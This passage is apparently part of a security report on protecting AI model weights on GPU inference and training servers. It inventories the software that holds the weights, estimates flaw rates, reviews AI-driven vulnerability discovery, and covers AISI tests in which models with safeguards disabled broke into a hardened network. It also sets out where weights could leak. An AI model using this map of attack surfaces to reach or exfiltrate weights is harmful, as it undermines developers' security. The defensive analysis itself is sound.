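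| NVIDIA GPU kernel modules | NVIDIA | Open | About 935,000 lines, October 2025 | Reaching; holding when they move weights |
| CUDA driver library | NVIDIA | Closed | None | Holding |
| GSP firmware | NVIDIA | Closed | 39 MB, 2022 | Reaching |
| Other NVIDIA GPU firmware | NVIDIA | Closed | None | Reaching |
| AMD GPU kernel driver | AMD | Open | 6.35 million lines, June 2026, mostly generated headers | Reaching; holding when it moves weights |
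| Boot firmware | AMI, Insyde, server makers | Mostly closed | None | Reaching |
| BMC firmware | AMI, server makers, OpenBMC | Mostly closed | None | Reaching |
| NCCL | NVIDIA | Open | None | Holding in fully sharded training, otherwise reaching |
| RCCL | AMD | Open | None | The same |
| UCX and libfabric | Several companies | Open | None | Reaching; holding if they carry plaintext weights |
| Network card drivers | NVIDIA, Broadcom and others | Mostly open | None | Reaching |
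| Network card firmware | NVIDIA, Broadcom and others | Closed | None | Reaching; holding if it carries plaintext weights |
| Network switches | NVIDIA, Arista, Cisco and others | Mostly closed | None | Ciphertext-only or holding, depending on encryption |
| NVLink switches | NVIDIA | Closed | None | Holding in fully sharded training unless the GPUs encrypt |
| Megatron Core's checkpoint writer | NVIDIA | Open | None | Holding |
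| Storage clients | Community led by DDN, cloud providers | Mostly open | None | Reaching; holding unless the training process encrypts |
| Storage servers | The same | Mixed | None | Holding unless the training node encrypts |
| GPUDirect Storage | NVIDIA | Partly open | None | Holding unless a GPU program encrypts |
| PyTorch | PyTorch Foundation | Open | 920,576 lines without Python code, version 2.12.0; about 1.2 million with it, undated | Holding |
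| cuBLAS, cuDNN and cuSPARSE | NVIDIA | Closed | None | Holding |
| Triton compiler | Community | Open | None | Reaching |
| NVRTC and NVIDIA's assembler | NVIDIA | Closed | None | Reaching |
| FlashInfer, FlashAttention and DeepGEMM | Separate projects | Open | None | Holding |
| vLLM | Community | Open | None | Holding |
| SGLang | LMSYS | Open | None | Holding |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Open, with some closed GPU programs | None | Holding |
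| Triton Inference Server | NVIDIA | Open | None | Holding |
| GDB, CUDA-GDB and CUPTI | GNU Project, NVIDIA | Mixed | None | Reaching; holding when they copy memory |

Only six of the 32 rows have a published size, and one of those is a file size rather than a line count. The 26 rows without a published size include every inference server and every collective communication library. Nine rows list software that holds plaintext weights in all normal use, and of these only PyTorch has a line count.

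The published counts for a virtual machine on an NVIDIA server add up to about 34 million lines: 30.5 million for Linux (including KVM and AMD's driver), 1.4 million for QEMU, 0.9 million for NVIDIA's kernel modules and 1.2 million for PyTorch with its Python code. A stricter count for an AMD server without a hypervisor comes to about 2.8 million: the 1.5 million lines of Linux and AMD's driver that Mai and colleagues considered relevant, nearly 0.4 million for AMD's application-side software and 0.9 million for PyTorch. Both totals are too low because they leave out software that nobody has counted.

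NVIDIA is the only supplier in 13 rows and one of several in four more. An NVIDIA node that runs vLLM depends on software written by thousands of people and released by about a dozen organizations, including a Linux distributor, a server maker, a firmware specialist such as AMI, the PyTorch Foundation and several small open-source projects.

### Flaws per thousand lines

If developers make mistakes at a steady rate, a program with fewer lines has fewer flaws. For *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub tested whether that rate changes over time by running its analysis tool, CodeQL, on every change to several thousand popular open-source projects over five years. A line written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. CodeQL's alerts are only suspected flaws, but GitHub used the same tests for every year, so the comparison over time is fair.

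*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) provides better evidence. It covers 312 published flaws in eight cryptographic libraries and tracks the libraries' size and complexity over 11 years. More complex libraries had more flaws. Developers introduced at least one vulnerability for every thousand lines they added to OpenSSL, which a loader may use to decrypt the shards. Half of the flaws in the eight libraries stayed exploitable for more than four years.

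*A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (2016) reports 0.07 vulnerabilities per thousand lines for version 6 of Tomcat, a web server written in Java. OpenSSL's rate is about 14 times as high, although one study counted lines added and the other counted lines in the finished program. Some figures are much higher, such as the 23 defects per thousand lines that *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective* (2015) cites from an early study, but these include ordinary bugs that would not help an attacker.

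The table applies a low rate and a rate ten times as high to three amounts of code. The smallest amount is the size of Honeycomb's trusted computing base.

| Code | Lines | Flaws at 0.1 per 1,000 lines | Flaws at 1 per 1,000 lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeycomb's trusted code | 82,000 | 8 | 82 |
| Stricter count for a node | 2.8 million | 280 | 2,800 |
| Whole repositories | 34 million | 3,400 | 34,000 |

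The estimates for a node run from 280 to 34,000 flaws, which is too wide a range to be useful as a forecast, but they do allow a comparison with the small system. Even if the small system had ten times as many flaws per line as the 2.8-million-line node, it would still have fewer in total, 82 against 280 at the low estimate.

### What line counts leave out

Code size is often a poor guide to where the flaws are. Blessing and colleagues cite a study of Windows Vista that found only a weak correlation between vulnerabilities and several measures of the code. They also found that cryptographic software gained flaws up to three times as fast as other software. The model in the Tomcat study predicted less than a tenth of the vulnerabilities Tomcat actually had.

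Small programs may also have more flaws per line. The Tomcat study suggests this, and *Quality of Open Source Systems* cites research at the telecoms company Ericsson that found fewer defects per line in reused components than in other components. Both findings are reasons against writing a new inference stack from scratch, since it would replace widely used code with code that nobody has used yet.

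The programming language affects which flaws are possible. Memory errors caused 37 percent of the flaws that Blessing and colleagues collected, and cryptographic mistakes caused 27 percent. Rewriting a C library in Rust could therefore remove many flaws without making it smaller.

Code gets safer with age, but slowly. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a study of 15 OpenBSD releases over 7.5 years. Reports of flaws in the original code became less frequent, but the median flaw had survived at least 2.6 years. Another study it reviews found that people kept discovering flaws in two web servers at a roughly constant rate, and concluded that finding and fixing them might not improve security much. New code also brings new flaws. Linux grew by about 563,000 lines in one recent release, which would add 56 flaws at the lower rate in the table, though most would probably be in drivers that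 an AI server never loads.

Published flaw counts also depend on how many people look for flaws and report them. Blessing and colleagues list 153 flaws for OpenSSL from 2010 to 2020, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL, the last two being offshoots of OpenSSL. Their low counts may reflect better code, less attention or different reporting habits. The researchers left both out of their main comparison because there were too few reports to generalize from.

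A line count also doesn't measure what an attacker could do with a flaw. Removing the 4.4 million lines of headers from AMD's driver would cut the total line count of an AMD node's repositories by about 13 percent but remove hardly any flaws, because most of those lines only name hardware registers. Fixing the few lines of SGLang that ran Python code hidden in chat templates removed a vulnerability with a severity score of 9.8.

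### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

Instead of removing code, developers could use AI models to find and fix its flaws before attackers find them. deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security products, expects developers eventually to use such models routinely and make code harder to exploit than ever. He expects a risky transition first, in which attackers use the same kind of models on software that defenders have not yet hardened.

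RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (August 2026) called for specialists from different industries to meet in cycles of four to six weeks, review what AI tools have found and write guidance for operators. The paper draws on discussions with more than two dozen experts and comes from the same RAND center as the work on inference-only data centers. It covers infrastructure in general, where operators often cannot replace old software.

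The largest published results come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected companies access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several of the inventory's suppliers are partners, including NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes details of the flaws once maintainers have had time to respond.

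The public records include several flaws in software that can reach plaintext weights:

- Two high-severity flaws in the Linux kernel let an ordinary user gain administrator rights.
- A medium-severity flaw in runc let a container image write to the host's files.
- A critical flaw in OpenSSL made a signature-checking function free memory that belonged to the program calling it.
- A high-severity flaw in Firecracker let a virtual machine write outside its assigned memory on the host.

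Firecracker has about a thirtieth as many lines of code as QEMU but still had a serious flaw. None of the public CVE records concerns NVIDIA's software, PyTorch or vLLM. That is weak evidence that they are safe, because many findings remain secret and partners can search their own code privately.

Anthropic's models have found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. By November 2, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about one in eight. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Companies fix their own code faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws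 in three weeks.

Outsiders have questioned these figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's published records in September and found 202 fixed flaws in one list, while the dashboard showed 421. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but he used Anthropic's records and still considers AI tools very useful for finding flaws. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details.

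OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. Its model GPT-5.5-Cyber examined more than 30 million lines of the Linux kernel and flagged hundreds of issues, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). It produced working attacks for some of these, including 24 that give an ordinary user administrator rights and eight that leak kernel memory addresses. An attacker who had taken over an inference server could use one of the 24 to escape its container. OpenAI also found three flaws in Chrome within days of developers introducing them. This is the best argument for repair, because a flaw that lasts only days gives attackers little time. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits still had to check every finding by hand because the models produced many false positives.

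### How fast attackers are improving

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete alone by how long a human expert would need. It times experts on over a third of the tasks and estimates the times for the rest. The length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), compared with its estimate of eight months a few months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and they succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure the two models precisely.

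The research firm Lyptus tested models against ten security professionals and estimated that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). Both estimates depend on a small number of long tasks or human testers, but they agree fairly well.

A harder test followed on December 1. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with network access but no login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run,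 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026) gives the totals as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network also ran Windows and had no GPUs, so the test is only indirect evidence about an AI cluster. However, AISI described its results as a lower bound, and said that open-weight models may reach similar skill in 2027.

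These skills make code size matter more than it used to. A human attacker would take years to read 30 million lines, so a flaw could survive because nobody had looked at it. A model can search the same code for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars if costs resemble those in AISI's test, though nobody has published the cost of a complete search. Defenders can use models too, but an attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed or not yet patched.

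### How long fixes take to arrive

Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software took two weeks on average to patch, by Anthropic's count in May. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites data from the security firm Mandiant showing that attackers exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch exists. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take offline any systems they cannot patch (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, 2026).

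Nobody has published how long a fix takes to reach a typical GPU cluster. NVIDIA took 81 days to release its patch for the Triton flaws that Wiz reported, and operators then had to install it. Installation can be quick. An operator with 1,000 inference servers would need 20 hours to update them all if it took 50 out of service at a time and spent an hour per group stopping the servers, installing a new driver and reloading the model. Testing the driver first probably takes longer, and a training run that spans the cluster has to stop while the operator replaces the driver. BMC firmware is slower to update because AMI's fixes go through the server makers.

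### When removing code helps more than repairing it

A simple model shows how many flaws defenders have to remove before their chances improve much. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding and using each flaw, and one flaw is enough to reach the weights. With *n* flaws, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^*n*. The table starts with the 2.8-million-line node at the lower flaw rate.

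| Action | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 280 | 94% |
| Fix one flaw in eight | 245 | 91% |
| Fix nine flaws in ten | 28 | 25% |
| Cut to 82,000 lines with the same flaw rate | 8 | 8% |
| Cut to 82,000 lines with ten times the flaw rate | 82 | 56% |

The 1 percent figure is invented, and real flaws differ greatly in how easy they are to find and use. But under any similar assumption, a modest reduction in flaws achieves little, whether by patching or deleting code. Cutting the code from 34 million lines to 2.8 million would lower the attacker's chance only from near certainty to 94 percent. To match a deep cut, AI-assisted repair would have to fix most of the flaws in the stack and keep up with new ones. Published results so far fall well short of that.

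Removal is the better choice for code that the job doesn't need, such as the compilers, debuggers and image decoders on a node that serves a text model. It takes effect as soon as the operator installs the smaller version, and it removes flaws that nobody has discovered. Its advantage is greatest where the supplier is slow to release fixes, as with optional BMC features.

Repair makes more sense than removal for open-source code that every request uses, such as Linux's memory management and PyTorch's basic operations. An operator could only remove that code by writing a replacement, which would have flaws of its own. A replacement makes the most sense when it is very small or its developers can prove it correct. An operator cannot run a GPU without its firmware and cannot change that firmware, so any fix has to come from the vendor.

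## How much further inference nodes can be cut than training clusters

A node that serves one finished model needs fewer functions than a training cluster. It computes no gradients, so it has no optimizer state and no checkpoints to write, and researchers don't need to run their own programs on it. For each function, an operator can drop the code, freeze it (approve one version and allow no other), or move it to machines that never hold plaintext weights.

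| Function | Inference node | Training cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing gradients | Drop | Freeze |
| Optimizer state | Drop | Freeze |
| Data loading | Move the handling of users' text | Move |
| Checkpoint writing | Drop | Freeze the writer, move the storage |
| Failure recovery | Freeze; a restart reloads the encrypted shards | Freeze in part; new faults may need new code |
| Researchers' own code | Drop | Move some of it, review the rest |
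| Model updates | Freeze the loader | Freeze; the weights change at every step |
| Communication between nodes | Drop if the model fits on one node | Freeze |

Data loading is the easiest function to move out of a training cluster. Separate machines can read and filter the training text and send the training servers only lists of token numbers. Failure recovery is much harder to move out. When an inference node crashes, the operator sends its users to another node and loses only the conversations in progress, but a training cluster has to restore terabytes of constantly changing numbers.

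An inference node can drop the functions that copy weights, among others. It has no legitimate reason to write the weights anywhere, so an operator can make its disks read-only and treat any large outgoing transfer as theft. An operator can't apply these rules to a training cluster that writes 12 TB every few hours. Training and inference differ less in the amount of code they need, because both use much of the same arithmetic, the same GPU driver and the same kernel.

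### Small programs for both jobs

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has written small programs for both inference and training. His llama2.c (2023) runs models of the Llama 2 design on an ordinary processor, in a single C file of about 700 lines. His llm.c (2024) trains GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and its version for ordinary processors has about 1,000 lines. The two models differ somewhat, but the comparison suggests that the mathematics of training needs only a few hundred more lines than inference.

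The GPU version of llm.c is longer, at about 5,000 lines in total. In 2024 Karpathy used it to train the largest GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters, in 24 hours on one server with eight H100s. The program used neither Python nor PyTorch but still relied on NVIDIA's driver, math libraries and NCCL.

At the rate achieved for seL4, verifying the 700 lines of llama2.c would take about two person-years. But llama2.c answers one request at a time and doesn't use a GPU, so no company could serve millions of customers with it. A small program also tends to grow when people start to depend on it. Georgi Gerganov's llama.cpp began in 2023 as a plain C++ program for running Meta's first Llama model on a laptop. It now supports many model families and kinds of hardware, and includes a web server.

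Tinygrad, which can train models as well as run them, is in between. A commenter on Hacker News put it at 18,935 lines of Python, about a sixtieth of PyTorch's size, and complained that the code was painful to read. Another said they would still rather try to understand all of tinygrad than all of PyTorch and the CUDA code and compilers beneath it. The line count is secondhand and undated, and it may be low partly because the code is dense, although the project tells contributors not to shorten code just to lower the count.

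### Removing code that a job doesn't use

An operator can also keep PyTorch and remove the parts a job never uses. In *MergeShuffle*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2026) recorded which code a program used and overwrote the rest, much as in their earlier study, but this time with an instruction that stops the program. Their tool then packed the remaining pieces into a smaller file.

One test ran a small image-recognition network in PyTorch on a CPU. The tool removed 95 percent of the libraries' 273 MB of code for inference and the same share for training. Zhang and Ali-Eldin found the same pattern in an earlier study of PyTorch on a GPU.

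| Code removed from PyTorch's libraries | Training | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small image model, ordinary functions | 93% | 93% |
| Small image model, GPU code by size | 75% | 75% |
| Language model with 65 million parameters, ordinary functions | 93% | 93% |
| Language model with 65 million parameters, GPU code by size | 72% | 73% |

The two jobs also used nearly the same ordinary functions. In PyTorch's main GPU library, both jobs used 94 percent of the functions that either one used for the language model. They had only 24 percent of their GPU programs in common. Most of the reduction therefore comes from fixing the job in advance, and much less from choosing inference over training, so a frozen training program could shrink about as much as a frozen inference server.

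The same technique removed 93 percent of the ordinary functions from the 170 libraries that vLLM loaded. That still left about 61,000 functions, far too many to verify. The test ran a 7-billion-parameter model on one typed request at a time, so it may have missed code that a busy server needs.

Trimming can remove malicious code that nobody has discovered. Zhang and Ali-Eldin installed the version of XZ Utils with the 2024 backdoor, recorded an ordinary login to the server, and trimmed the library to the code that login used. Ordinary logins still worked, but the backdoor did not. This protection fails when malicious code runs during normal use, as the LiteLLM malware did, because trimming keeps whatever code ran during the recording.

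The recording also has to include rare events. If it misses an unusual request, that request may later make the trimmed server run overwritten code and crash, so the operator should turn off core dumps first.

Operators can remove whole packages more easily than parts of libraries. In a study of 15 machine-learning containers, Zhang and colleagues found that up to 80 percent of a container's contents could be unnecessary, and that the excess raised the number of known vulnerabilities by up to 99 percent. Many of the vulnerabilities came from Linux packages installed as dependencies of other packages. The machine-learning packages themselves had few reported vulnerabilities, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that the code needs more scrutiny.

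### Minimal guest images

Some companies have applied this to the guest operating system of a confidential virtual machine. Tinfoil, which runs AI models inside such machines, uses a minimal version of Ubuntu with a stripped-down kernel and read-only disks. Anyone can rebuild the image from its published inputs and get the same bytes. Tinfoil kept Ubuntu because GPU work needs its broad support for drivers and packages. The inference server still runs inside the guest with the weights.

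NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a small guest virtual machine that has a pared-down set of files and a small NVIDIA program to start the system, instead of a general Linux distribution. Each group of containers runs in its own guest, so a flaw in one guest's kernel doesn't directly expose the others.

A second NVIDIA design allows more software in the guest, but only what is on a strict list. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image holds the inference server, the software that requests attestation, startup code, the GPU libraries, a tool for setting up certificates and a health check, and "nothing else". Nobody can log in, and any emergency access needs separate approval. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* leaves the hardening to the model provider.

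Supporting a GPU adds a lot of software to a minimal image. Privasys publishes images for confidential virtual machines, including one for ordinary processors and one for NVIDIA GPUs. The two have the same layout and protections, but the GPU image adds NVIDIA's driver, the container toolkit and the CUDA toolkit, which includes compilers and a debugger. An operator who compiles the GPU programs elsewhere could leave out most of the CUDA toolkit but not the driver.

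None of these companies gives a line count for its image, and their aims differ. Tinfoil prepares its weight files from models on Hugging Face, and its main promise is to keep customers' conversations private. Its system is therefore evidence that a stripped-down guest can run a real service, but not that such a guest could resist a determined weight thief.

### VECODI on a microcontroller

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) reports a much deeper cut, from 34,865 lines of trusted code to 1,523, on a microcontroller, the kind of small chip that runs a sensor or camera. Its processor has a protected area, called the Secure World, which holds the device's keys. The usual way to protect a model is to run the inference code there too, and most of the 34,865 lines are a library of neural network routines.

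VECODI moves the inference code into a third area in ordinary memory. The Secure World decrypts the secret part of the model into this area, keeps other software out of it, and wipes it at the end. Only the code for these tasks and for checking users' permissions remains in the Secure World. An inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 milliseconds more than without the protection.

This result doesn't carry over to a GPU server. The inference code no longer runs in the Secure World, but it still handles the decrypted weights, and Kiri and colleagues rely on the model's owner to write code that doesn't leak them. The trusted computing base for keeping the weights secret includes that code plus the 1,523 new lines, so it is hardly smaller than before. Moving the inference code out of the Secure World does prevent a flaw in it from exposing the device's other secrets.

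The microcontroller also has no GPU, so it needs no GPU driver or firmware. Its model takes up 76 KB, about 13 million times less than the trillion-parameter model, and about half of the model is unencrypted in the test. The device does nothing else during an inference, while a GPU server has to handle many users at once.

The design's usage limit could still be useful on a server. The Secure World counts how often each customer has run the model and enforces a limit that the inference code can't change. An operator could enforce a similar request limit from outside the inference server, so that an attacker who hacked the server couldn't raise it.

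### Removing layers from an inference node

The next table starts with a virtual machine running vLLM on an NVIDIA server, then removes or replaces one layer at a time. It uses the published line counts for Linux, QEMU, NVIDIA's kernel modules and PyTorch.

| Step | Change | Published lines left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 34.0 million |
| 1 | Turn on confidential mode, which shuts out QEMU and the host | 32.6 million |
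| 2 | Build the guest's kernel with only the parts a GPU server needs | 3.6 million |
| 3 | Remove debuggers, compilers, image decoders and login services | 3.6 million |
| 4 | Replace PyTorch and vLLM with a program the size of tinygrad | 2.5 million |
| 5 | Leave out the driver's display code | 2.4 million |

The second step removes the most lines but a much smaller share of the risk, because most of those lines are drivers that the server would never have loaded. The estimate for this step uses the 1.5 million lines that Mai and colleagues counted for Honeycomb. That count includes AMD's driver, so it is only a rough guide to an NVIDIA node. The third step removes tools that can copy the weights or create new GPU programs beside them. It doesn't change the total, because nobody has counted the lines in those tools, but it may improve security more than the second step.

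After the fifth step, the kernel and NVIDIA's kernel modules make up about 99 percent of the counted lines. Verifying them at seL4's rate would take nearly 7,000 person-years. Several closed-source parts also remain, including the CUDA library that talks to the driver, the GPU's firmware and the processor's security firmware.

Most of the steps would work equally well on a training server, except confidential mode in a large cluster, because it blocks the direct connection between network cards and GPUs. A training server would also need NCCL, a checkpoint writer and a storage client, none of which has a published size. By OpenNN's count, removing the part of PyTorch that includes its training support would cut the 3.6 million lines by only about 10 percent.

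### Whether the driver and firmware set a floor

Operators can replace a GPU driver, at least on some hardware. tinygrad's *AM Driver* runs inside the application and controls recent AMD graphics cards while AMD's kernel driver is unloaded. It is simpler than AMD's driver partly because it does less, with one queue for calculations and one for copying data. That suits a node that runs a single model, since the application already holds the weights and no other program shares the GPU.

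The cards are consumer products, though, and data center GPUs may be harder to support. Direct transfers between GPUs also require a system without an IOMMU, so an operator who wanted them would remove a hardware defense along with a large driver.

Honeycomb and ASCEND-CC avoid trusting the driver in other ways, though ASCEND-CC needed changes to the accelerator's firmware. Operators therefore have to trust the driver only if they accept the vendor's design.

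The firmware is much harder to cut. The tinygrad driver reloads all of the GPU's firmware when it fully resets the card. Nova, the Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs, starts NVIDIA's GSP firmware and sends it instructions through a queue, according to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*. Counting only drivers like these would understate the system's size, because the firmware does much of the work.

Training clusters use the same GPUs and firmware as inference nodes, so the firmware can't be cut any further for inference. Only the chip maker can reduce how much of it must be taken on trust, by publishing it, proving parts of it correct or designing a chip that needs less.

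### Large models and frequent changes

Many services can't run on a single self-contained node. At two bytes per parameter, the trillion-parameter model needs two nodes. Large providers spread models across more nodes for speed. Spreading a mixture-of-experts model across many GPUs lets each GPU process larger batches. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described serving its 671-billion-parameter models with separate groups of servers for reading prompts and writing answers. Each reading group had four servers, and each writing group had 18.

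A service like this needs much of a training cluster's networking software, which can access the weights even when the network links don't carry them. An operator could instead serve from one node, which would be slower but closer to the isolated designs of RAND and the SL5 Task Force. The operator would then have to buy more accelerators, and a very large model might not fit on one node.

Using more GPUs also leaves slightly more code in place. Zhang and Ali-Eldin removed 89 percent of the blocks of GPU code from vLLM's libraries when it ran on one H100, and about 85 percent when it ran on eight A100s. They attribute the lower figure to the extra GPU programs needed when a model is split across GPUs, though the two tests also used different chips and models.

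Frequent updates are another obstacle. An operator who followed vLLM's two-week release schedule would have to approve 26 versions a year. NVIDIA requires a new approval even when only the startup settings change. Tinfoil automates part of this. Each release of a model's software produces a new set of expected measurements, which Tinfoil signs and records in a public log. The request router then sends requests only to servers whose measurements match.

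These systems freeze the software between releases and record every change. That catches unapproved software, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has reviewed the approved software closely. An operator can update less often, but must then keep known flaws for longer or apply security fixes to an old version.

Reinforcement learning suits a frozen node least, because it runs inference during training, and the servers that attempt tasks receive new weights throughout the run. Tinfoil fixes a hash of the weights in each release, so a run that changed the weights every ten minutes would need 144 releases a day. But the weights don't have to be part of the approved image. An operator who cares only about secrecy could freeze the loader's code and let it accept any weights the trainer has signed.

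The servers would still need a fast connection to the trainer, through which any of them could receive a complete copy of the newest weights. They often also run tools or programs that the model writes, which the operator could move to machines without weights. For security, these inference servers belong with the training cluster, even if they run the same software as servers that answer customers.

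### What a training cluster could do

A developer could freeze the software for the main training run first. The run uses the same program for weeks or months, so engineers could test, trim and sign it once. The recording used to decide what to trim would have to include rare events such as recovery from a failed server, or the trimmed program might stop at the first hardware fault. Bugs would still appear during the run, and each fix would need a new review while thousands of GPUs sat idle or kept training with the bug.

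Separating roles would reduce the number of machines that hold weights. The machines that prepare data, schedule jobs and collect measurements don't need the weights, and neither do storage servers if the training servers encrypt each checkpoint before sending it. Evaluation servers do need the weights, but they are inference nodes and could run one of the minimal images. The training servers would be left with the GPU programs, the optimizer, the communication library and the checkpoint writer.

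Scheduling software usually controls the machines that run the jobs. If a scheduler can start any program on a training server, an attacker who takes over the scheduler can start one that reads the weights. The training servers would therefore have to refuse programs without a valid signature, even when the scheduler requests them.

Researchers' access is the hardest part to change. Researchers could test new ideas on small models whose theft would matter little, and use the protected model only for ideas that worked. They would then submit code and get back measurements, without logging in to a machine that held the weights. A build server like the one in Anthropic's loader design could sign the code after review.

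Suppose, for illustration, that researchers submit 200 programs a day and each takes half an hour to review. Reviewing them all would take about 12 engineers working full time, whereas a main training run might need only a few reviews a month. Reviewers can miss a program that hides weights in its results, so the operator would also need to limit the size of the results.

Some research, such as interpretability, needs more than measurements, and a new training method may change how the program handles every weight. A developer could offer a fixed set of approved queries for common interpretability work, such as returning the activations for a given sentence. For anything else, the developer would have to choose between slower research and letting new code run on the machines that hold the weights.
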